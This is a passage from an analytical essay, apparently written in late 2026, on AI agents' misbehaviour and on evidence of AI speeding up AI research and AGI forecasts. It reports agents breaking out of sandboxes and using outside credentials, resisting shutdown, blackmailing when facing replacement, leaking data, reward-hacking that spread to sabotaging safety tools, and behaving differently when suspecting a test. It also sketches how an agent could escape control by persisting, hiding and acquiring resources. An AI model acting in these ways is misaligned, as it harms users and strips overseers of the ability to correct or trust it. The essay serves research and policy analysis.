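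Newer models do much better on one test of this behaviour. Anthropic ran its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running an agent) and counted how often they used files or login credentials from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026). Mythos 5.2 is also better at finding software flaws, so the improvement didn't come from a loss of skill.

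OpenAI's results vary more between tests. GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority in OpenAI's own test, but the AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that, in simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people will later install. A model trained not to misbehave in the ways its developers test for may still misbehave in other ways.

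### Goals left over from training

It is harder to show that training has given an agent a goal its developers didn't intend. In *The Shadow Self*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful behaviour when nobody asks for it. They had a language model write workplace scenarios, each of which gives an agent a job, a problem, some tools, a harmless solution and a fact that might lead it to choose a harmful one. In one example, the agent is summarising patient records at an overwhelmed hospital as ambulances arrive, and one of its tools can send the records to an outside service for faster processing.

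The researchers started with 2,500 scenarios and kept 1,396 after removing near-duplicates and any that were unrealistic or contained harmful instructions. They ran 21 agents on these and had GPT-4o judge whether each one took the risky action. People who checked 60 of the runs agreed with that judgment 95% of the time.

On average, agents took the risky action in 20.9% of scenarios. The best agent, running Claude 4.5, did so in 10.7%. The rate was higher when agents were tempted to take a shortcut (26.0%) than when they were tempted to resist being shut down (15.8%). The rate also varied with the kind of harm. Agents leaked sensitive data in 41.5% of the scenarios about data but resorted to blackmail in only 0.3% of those about blackmail. Chen and colleagues suggest that blackmail is clearly illegal and easy for a model to recognise as wrong, while the harm from a data leak is often indirect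 and comes later.

Every scenario contains a temptation, so 20.9% isn't an estimate of how often agents misbehave in ordinary work. It also isn't clear that the agents had hidden goals. Chen and colleagues read 20 of the failures and found that in 16 the agent had recognised the competing values and put efficiency or convenience first. Training may have taught the agent to value speed above almost everything, or the agent may just have judged these cases badly. An agent with a persistent goal would pursue the same aim across very different scenarios, even when that made it do the assigned task somewhat worse, and the experiment didn't test for this.

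The study does show that a model's moral judgement is a poor guide to its actions, which weakens Thorstad's argument that models can explain why certain behaviour would be wrong. When asked whether the risky action was ethical, GPT-4.1 approved of it in 3.25% of cases. When offered a harmless alternative, it preferred the risky action in 13.5% of cases, and when acting as an agent, it took the risky action in 20%. A prompt telling it to avoid anything legally or ethically questionable reduced the 20% rate only to 17%. The prompt prevented the risky action in about 8% of scenarios but introduced it in another 5%.

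An experiment Anthropic published in November 2025 provides better evidence that an unintended aim can spread from one task to others. The company trained an experimental model on real coding tasks, where it learned to cheat for a high score. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in products.

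A model can also pick up unwanted tendencies from its training text. In tests in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail or similar misconduct in up to 96% of scenarios, most often when it faced replacement or a conflict between its goals, according to The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic now believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to survive. The company says it has completely removed the behaviour from newer models, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. Developers can apparently remove such a tendency once they know about it, so undiscovered ones are a bigger worry.

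### Harmful goals of the agent's own

To do harm in pursuit of a goal it set for itself, an agent would have to choose a harmful goal and keep working towards it when people told it to do something else. Agents choose projects when given free time, but nobody has tested how firmly they stick to those projects.

The closest examples of goals an AI formed itself come from simulations. Anthropic describes models that pursued a motive of their own against a user's instructions, such as protecting another model or steering a human colleague. The agents in its case studies altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. No user had asked for these things, so they look more like self-formed goals than the attacks on real companies do. But the model may have learned in training to side with other AI systems, in which case the goal is better described as a product of its training.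 The incidents Bengio cites, in which agents coordinated towards goals nobody had specified, are ambiguous in the same way.

Where a harmful goal comes from affects how developers can detect it. They might find a goal that came from training by testing the model before release. If an agent forms a new goal after months of work and keeps it in its notes, they would have to monitor the agent while people are using it.

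### When a model suspects a test

Much of this evidence comes from tests, and models increasingly recognise them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the AI Security Institute reports that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the result can be badly misleading. Let s be the share of scenarios in which it is suspicious. Then

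measured rate of misbehaviour = s × (rate when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (rate when not suspicious)

Suppose the model is suspicious in 96% of scenarios (s = 0.96) and the measured rate of misbehavior is 3%. If suspicion makes no difference, the model misbehaves in 3% of scenarios whether or not it is suspicious. If it never misbehaves when suspicious, it must misbehave in 75% of the remaining scenarios, since 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.03. The measured rate is the same in both cases. These numbers are only an illustration, because the 96% and Anthropic's sandbox figures come from different tests.

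Suspecting that a scenario is fictional could also make a model behave worse, because harming a fictional company hurts nobody. Chen and colleagues tried to measure the effect by telling GPT-4.1 either that its situation was real or that it was a simulation. It took the risky action in 21.25% of the "real" scenarios and 18.75% of the simulated ones. The difference is ten scenarios out of 400, which could easily be chance, though Chen and colleagues consider it meaningful. A model may also not believe what it is told.

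Records of real use largely avoid this problem. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, says the company's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Any single response is therefore unlikely to do so, but a model that gave ten million responses a day could still circumvent restrictions almost a thousand times a day. Monitoring also misses whatever it isn't designed to recognise. For example, Anthropic did not find the police tip for 72 days.

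### Engineering failures or a sign of general agency

There is a good case for treating the 2026 incidents as ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic and its testing partner had mistakenly left the hacking tests connected to the internet, and the instructions for the task that led to the police tip didn't mention forms. Both faults have obvious fixes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, then blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also reviewed recent evaluations that used its own sandbox software and found that models had used some mistakes in the sandbox setup, but none had broken out to reach outside systems.

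On the other hand, nobody programmed the harmful steps. Engineers can usually trace a fault in ordinary software to a line of code and remove it by correcting that line. An agent looks for some way to finish its task, so if a repair blocks one improper method, the agent may find another. A rule about web forms, for example, wouldn't have protected the paid data. If an agent can get through a hardened network that its testers designed to have no way in, its developers are unlikely to anticipate every improper method.

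These incidents clearly count as a practical problem, if that means one that gives a developer a reason to act differently, because they led Anthropic to cut off internet access for an entire class of tests. It is less clear that general agency caused them. The police tip required hardly any, and the more skilful attacks all took place in computer networks, where current agents are strongest. The attacks show that agents can pursue assigned goals past unfamiliar obstacles in one broad field, which was enough to cause trouble even though it is less than Constantin meant by general agency.

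### From local harm to loss of control

People use "loss of control" to mean very different things. Chen and colleagues apply it to any action by an agent that falls outside human ethical norms, so a single leaked patient record counts. In a report on the risks of its own models, Anthropic (2025) used a narrower category, which covered only autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe and left out faults such as flattery and cheating on coding tests. Anthropic concluded that its models from the summer of 2025 posed no significant risk of this kind. Today's models are much more capable, so that conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them.

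People lose control of an AI system when they can no longer stop or correct it, regardless of how much harm it does. A criminal who used agents to shut down a country's hospitals would cause enormous harm but still have full control of the agents. Anthropic took more than two months to notice the police tip, but the run had ended long before then and the harm wasn't growing. If an agent had copied itself to other companies' computers, or earned money and rented more of them, each day of delay would have made it harder to stop.

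To get out of control in this way, an agent would have to keep going after its task ended, avoid detection and obtain resources. Agents have shown some of the necessary skills in tests, but none is known to have combined them outside a laboratory for long enough to prevent people from intervening.

Even this wouldn't require a goal the AI formed itself. Instrumental convergence also applies to assigned goals, provided they are large and lasting. A thief could tell an agent to steal as much money as possible and never stop. The agent would have a reason to hide and keep itself running, and the thief might not be able to call it off.

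## Whether AI is speeding up its own development

Past progress gives a rough idea of how soon agents might acquire the skills to escape human control, but it could be a poor guide because AI now does a growing share of AI research. A capability that would have taken ten years at the old pace takes five if research goes twice as fast, and less if research keeps accelerating. In 2023, Constantin predicted that agentic AGI was more than ten years away, assuming that people would be doing the research.

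### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute (the computing used to train models), headcount and the use of AI. The data covered models Anthropic had never released, though METR didn't try them itself.

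Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has clear instructions and a result that someone can grade. METR said it wouldn't have been surprised by a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well.

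The estimate also fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could be read as showing a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise steady rate of progress. That reading no longer fits once unreleased internal models are included, and the estimate rises from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9.

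Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. When a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions, White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not hand over the full report. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard to verify. METR's judgement deserves more trust than a company's own because METR takes no payment from AI companies (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). Still, a reader relying only on the published numbers could reasonably conclude that the acceleration is much smaller.

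Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the cause. In August the company reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

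### How much of the increase came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the explanation. However, EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. AI had not yet carried out major, high-impact training work independently.

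Several causes of faster progress multiply each other, so the natural way to take 80% of a doubling is on a logarithmic scale:

AI's contribution = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

Everything else then contributes a factor of 2^0.2, or about 1.15, and the two factors multiply to 2. Taking 80% of the extra progress instead would give 1.8, so the choice of scale makes little difference, much less than the choice of starting figure.

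| Estimate of the acceleration | Total | AI's contribution, if it caused 80% |
|---|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | 2 | 1.7 |
| Low figure that METR also finds plausible | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| High figure that METR also finds plausible | 3 | 2.4 |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Analysis with all developers included | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The 80% could be wrong as well. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests that the whole doubling may have come from reasoning models, which Anthropic may have benefited from a year later than OpenAI. Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. When OpenAI introduced them in 2024, the best models on Epoch's index also began to improve about twice as fast, and almost all of that change came from OpenAI. Nobody credited coding agents with the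 2024 change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives this some support. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. It attributes most of the current pace to AI, but Anthropic redacted its reasons. New models should help settle the question. If a one-off improvement in training caused the change, progress should continue at the new rate, whereas growing help from AI should raise the rate further unless something else holds it back.

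### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than a factor of two.

AI progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If compute used to supply a third of progress and grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast for the overall pace of progress to double, because 1/3 + (2/3 × 2.5) = 2. If compute used to supply half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to between 2 and 3 to allow for uncertainty.

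Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour speeds up, making algorithmic progress two to three times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner when research goes faster, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about 10 times as much, as if every researcher at the company lived through ten days for each day that passes outside it.

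It also roughly matches informal Slack polls at Anthropic, which staff answered with emoji reactions. The speed-up they reported reached about 12x in October.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli first found this convincing and then changed his mind. His main objection in Tadepalli (2026), *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute but not in experimental compute. A company whose researchers had become much more productive would be crazy not to give them more compute for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), he uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

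algorithmic progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

L is research labour and C is experimental compute. If compute stays on its old trend, researchers have to work about 5.3 times as fast to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. With twice as much experimental compute, they have to work only 3 times as fast. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half.

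This argument rests on what Anthropic had reason to do, since the public doesn't know how much experimental compute it used. If the company bought more compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. The distinction matters more for policy, because a limit on research compute would slow AI development considerably if experiments are a large part of the explanation. Tadepalli's analysis supports this kind of rule.

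He also distrusts the self-reports. A speed-up of 7 would mean, in the same model, that Anthropic would sooner lose 91% of its experimental compute, or 98% of its researchers, than give up its best AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the typical answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best AI instead of the older GPT-5.2. If a team is equally happy with better AI and 30% less compute, then

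L^0.55 × 0.7^0.45 = 1, so L ≈ 1.3

A speed-up of 1.3 would raise overall progress by only 10 to 12%. This probably understates AI's total help, because it leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 was already contributing. Tadepalli also expects the true figure to be somewhat higher. The question was still a good one, because saying what you would give up is much harder than saying you work ten times as fast.

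Other estimates of the speed-up fall in between. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and concise as before, every model he tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey by METR (2026), participants said that AI tools had made them about three times as fast but had raised the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2 times. METR had reasons to suspect that even these answers were too high. In its spring review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had also complained that the company's own staff survey was small and badly framed, and so provided little evidence about risk.

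AI can speed up one part of a job much more than the job as a whole. A doctor who dictates notes to an AI might finish them in a tenth of the time but see only a few more patients a day. Similarly, a researcher whose code takes an hour instead of a week may still have to wait for a training run, and ten quick experiments can all fail.

### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind's evidence looks quite different from Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but the company credited this to more compute and organisational investment.

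A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, November 2026, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*). The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they don't quite contradict each other. If ideas are getting harder to find, a lab might need a lot of help from AI just to keep improving at its old rate. The lab may also have changed during the month. Where the statements do conflict, the October report is better evidence because it includes measurements, and people have a chance to make their work sound impressive in interviews.

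Tadepalli takes DeepMind's recent success as evidence against AI greatly speeding up its own development. Many people, including him, had stopped counting DeepMind as a leading lab because they thought better internal models would keep OpenAI and Anthropic ahead. Its new models then did very well on benchmarks. If AI's help were decisive, a lab with weaker internal AI shouldn't have been able to catch up. This is suggestive, but DeepMind's internal models may not have been weaker, and Google's enormous amount of compute could have helped it catch up.

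OpenAI's evidence concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In November the company published the losses of 13 models, which measure how badly each one predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to these losses. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely continuations a model is choosing between, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second.

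This looks even more dramatic than Anthropic's doubling, but it covers only part of training and a few months of new models, and it doesn't show the cause. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a simple explanation. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. When the company solved its problems, it could apply all those ideas together and use compute it had accumulated. If so, loss would fall very quickly for a while, even if AI had contributed nothing, and then go back to falling at roughly the old rate.

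Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in December, and his *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) notes that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. The broader capability indices show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's hypothesis for this mismatch is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). If so, a model could be much better at predicting text without an equal gain on tasks where it has plenty of room to think.

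### Whether the acceleration can continue

If METR is right that AI has doubled the pace of AI development at Anthropic, the change could be a single step up or the start of something much faster. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the possible feedback loop in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026). Better models do more research work, which increases the total research effort, which in turn produces better models. The loop speeds up only if each of these effects is strong enough.

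Davidson takes METR's findings as good evidence that better models supply a lot of extra labour, more than he had expected. He is much less sure how much that labour helps when compute for experiments is limited. The doubling is evidence against the extreme view that extra labour is nearly useless unless compute grows faster too. But compute could still cap the acceleration at several times today's pace, and nothing at Anthropic has tested that yet. Some algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers couldn't discover them without a very large training run.

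*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next twelve months. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how carefully METR ruled them out.

### Checkable tasks and general agency

All of this evidence is about tasks that a person or a computer can grade. METR warned that AECI may not reflect progress on less well-defined work, and a model could also improve on benchmarks by overfitting to them. Tadepalli argues that even if AI fully automated AI research, it might still not become better than people at everything else, because that could depend on data from outside the field that no amount of research can replace.

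The difference can be large. Suppose general agency would take ten more years of research at the old pace, and AI speeds up only the half of this work that has checkable results:

time needed = 10 × (0.5/a + 0.5)

Here a is the factor by which the checkable half speeds up. Doubling its pace cuts the total to 7.5 years. Making it ten times as fast cuts the total to 5.5 years, of which the slow half takes 5.

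Running the tea shop is an example of slow work. A company training an agent to do it well would have to learn which decisions made money, and a month of trading takes a month however fast the agent's code runs. Simulated shops would be quicker, but their customers would be only as realistic as the designers could make them. Choosing what to work on is another example. AI can run an experiment and report the result, but the models that METR asked to design new tests of AI did badly.

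However, some of what Constantin thought was missing has turned out to be testable. Learning the rules of an unfamiliar game by playing it is quite close to what she meant by having a world model, and the best models went from failing at this on ARC-AGI-3 to mastering it within eight months. But researchers have hardly any tests for the ability to keep a goal through a real change of concepts, so they would have trouble telling whether a thousand extra experiments had improved it.

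Faster progress on checkable tasks can make AI more dangerous even if general agency doesn't arrive any sooner. Developers can easily check whether an agent has broken into a network, for example, so they can train for that skill and measure it.

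## When forecasters expect general AI, and why their dates differ

Forecasts made in 2026 for the arrival of general AI range from 2027 to around 2050. Much of the spread arises because forecasters are predicting different milestones, though they also disagree about how fast AI will improve.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when AI will reach two milestones. The first is the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), reached when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. The second is top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

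Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his estimate in an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argued for later dates in a discussion with Kokotajlo, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026). DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal Magazine that he expects AGI as early as 2028, according to 24matins (*Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028*, 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives "minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg (*Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

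The latest dates come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the survey, which ran in April and May.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | SAR | Likely during 2027 |
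| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | Superintelligence: AI much better than people at almost everything | About 1 in 3 within a year |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI": AI that can do the cognitive things people typically can | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI: the full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 |
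| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | An intelligence explosion that makes AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI that outdoes strong professionals in every non-physical occupation, at limited cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |

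The AI Futures Project and Christiano both assume that nobody deliberately slows development down.

LEAP's definition is much stricter than Legg's. The AI must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. If AI overtook lawyers and programmers in 2029 but psychotherapists only in 2045, the date would be 2045. The panel also had to forecast when most of its members would agree that such a system existed, so a TED-AI that a company kept for its own research wouldn't count.

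The 2050 figure is also easy to misread, because it applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thinks 80% likely. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The same sum gives about 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, which puts the even-odds date somewhere after 2050. (Multiplying medians like this is only approximate.)

The definition of AGI alone can move a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median forecast for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

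### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The project's main model simulates AI research in three stages. In the first, AI takes over a company's coding. The model estimates when an automated coder (AC), an AI that can replace the whole coding staff, will arrive by extending METR's time horizon trend to the length of task the forecasters think an AC could handle. In the second stage, AI improves at research taste, the skill of choosing directions and learning from experiments, until it matches the best human researcher and SAR arrives. In the third, AI does the research by itself, and the model estimates how quickly it improves. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different guesses about compute, staffing and how fast good ideas run out.

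Nobody knows which time horizon an AC would need, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up coding. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's best guesses were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an AC at an uplift of 20. Those guesses put the AC 5 × log₂(19) months away, or about 21 months, in May 2028. A doubling time of 3.5 months, which the three forecasters derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, would move the date up to November 2027. Starting from an uplift of 1.2 would delay it to about May 2029. METR had found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though it thought its study underestimated the figure.

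The November update uses several simple extrapolations to date SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| AI's research taste keeps improving at its recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| The speed-up that staff report keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| The share of tasks that Anthropic has automated keeps rising | Late 2027 |
| Each point on a general capability index keeps adding more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
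| The full model, using only runs that match the measured acceleration | February 2027 |

These dates agree less impressively than they seem to, because the methods draw heavily on evidence from one company.

For the last row, Lifland and colleagues start from the speed-up of 1.7 due to AI that METR's estimates for Anthropic imply. They discard every simulated future in which the speed-up hadn't reached 1.7 by November 2026, and look at when SAR arrives in the rest. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, fewer than 4% of the simulated futures remain. The dates get later when the forecasters also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May, because the growth from May to November was slower than in most of the remaining futures.

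A result that surprising may mean that the world is following one of the model's rare fast paths. It may also mean that the model is badly built or that 1.7 is too high. Suppose someone is 80% sure beforehand that the model and the measurement are both sound, and thinks a reading of 1.7 has a 4% chance if they are and a 30% chance if they aren't. After seeing the reading, this person's confidence should fall to

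(0.8 × 0.04) / (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 35%

The inputs are invented, but any similar numbers would have the same effect. Lifland and colleagues looked for reasons their model had been wrong but reached no firm conclusion. They also used the filtered runs to judge which settings were plausible for the research taste extrapolation, so the other simple extrapolations provide more independent support for a date in 2027, although one of them points to mid-2028.

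### Later, then earlier

The group became known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superhuman during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later because superhuman AI could arrive much later than 2027 but not much earlier. Lifland's median for a superhuman coder was 2030. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gave a demanding definition of a superhuman coder. The company had to be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many agents as it had researchers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder.

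In December 2025, the new model's forecast date for full automation of coding was three to five years later than the previous one. Most of the change came from modeling differently how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated, and less came from new data. During 2026, the median dates for full automation of coding moved earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
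| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In August, Lifland gave a one in ten chance that AC would come after October 2070. By November, both forecasters expected SAR, a harder milestone than AC, in 2027.

Part of this change came from new evidence. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain that METR's time horizons were doubling faster than they had assumed. But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the horizon an AC would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This cut may have been sensible, but it was a judgement that no measurement required him to make.

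Kwa, the METR researcher who had estimated coding agents' effect on researchers' output, complained in February that the model has 33 parameters and that one of them could move the date of AC from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon gets easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) presents his alternative, which has eight parameters. If AI can do a fraction f of research tasks almost instantly and people must do the rest, research labour speeds up by

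1 / (1 − f)

so automating half the tasks doubles the pace and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa estimated that f was between a quarter and a half in January 2026 and would pass 99% around 2032. He put little weight on the exact year, but thought any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hit a wall or people slowed it. His model predates the Anthropic assessment.

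### From AI research to everything else

The AI Futures Project expects TED-AI soon after SAR, though it describes its model's translation from research ability to general ability as "very rough". Tadepalli calls the link between the two milestones a key assumption of the model and notes that people who expect later dates usually dispute it. He doesn't try to settle that dispute, but he points out that METR studied only how AI speeds up AI research. METR's work therefore provides no evidence on whether a superhuman AI researcher would soon master law or medicine.

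The forecast can be split in two:

chance of TED-AI before 2028 = chance of SAR in time × chance that TED-AI then follows in time

Suppose two people both give SAR a 60% chance of arriving early enough. If one gives general competence an 80% chance of then following in time and the other gives it 20%, their forecasts for TED-AI are 48% and 12%.

Kokotajlo answers that the remaining weaknesses of AI, such as needing far more data than people do, are research problems. He expects that once AI does all the research, these weaknesses will disappear fairly quickly, leaving systems that learn flexibly from any kind of experience. Christiano thinks even an AI trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it.

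An automated researcher couldn't speed up a month of trading at the tea shop. But it might invent a learning method that learns as much from one month of trading as today's methods learn from a hundred, and it could test that method on existing data. Whether such a method is possible is an open question about algorithms, and neither side has much evidence.

Erdil questions an earlier step, whether research by AI would set off an explosion at all. In a "software-only singularity", AI keeps improving itself with a roughly fixed supply of compute and real-world data, so that perhaps ten years of progress take six months. He puts the chance of this over the next three years at 10 to 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. Forecasters can also agree about what current models lack and still disagree about dates. Patel has argued for a year and a half that AI's lack of basic learning abilities limits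 its usefulness at work, but he still expects superintelligence by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel, 2026).

### Work without clear answers

The extrapolations assume that AI will keep improving at choosing research directions, a task whose results can't be checked immediately. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable results and on open-ended ones. They had leading agents do open-ended AI research and sent the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who unambiguously rejected them.

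If this weakness persists, it delays SAR as well as TED-AI. A company that had automated all its coding but still needed people to decide what was worth trying would not give up its researchers. The result will date quickly, though, because the tests predate the models of autumn 2026, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat them with newer models. A few papers that reviewers accepted would be better evidence for an early SAR than another rise in benchmark scores.

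### The pace of institutions

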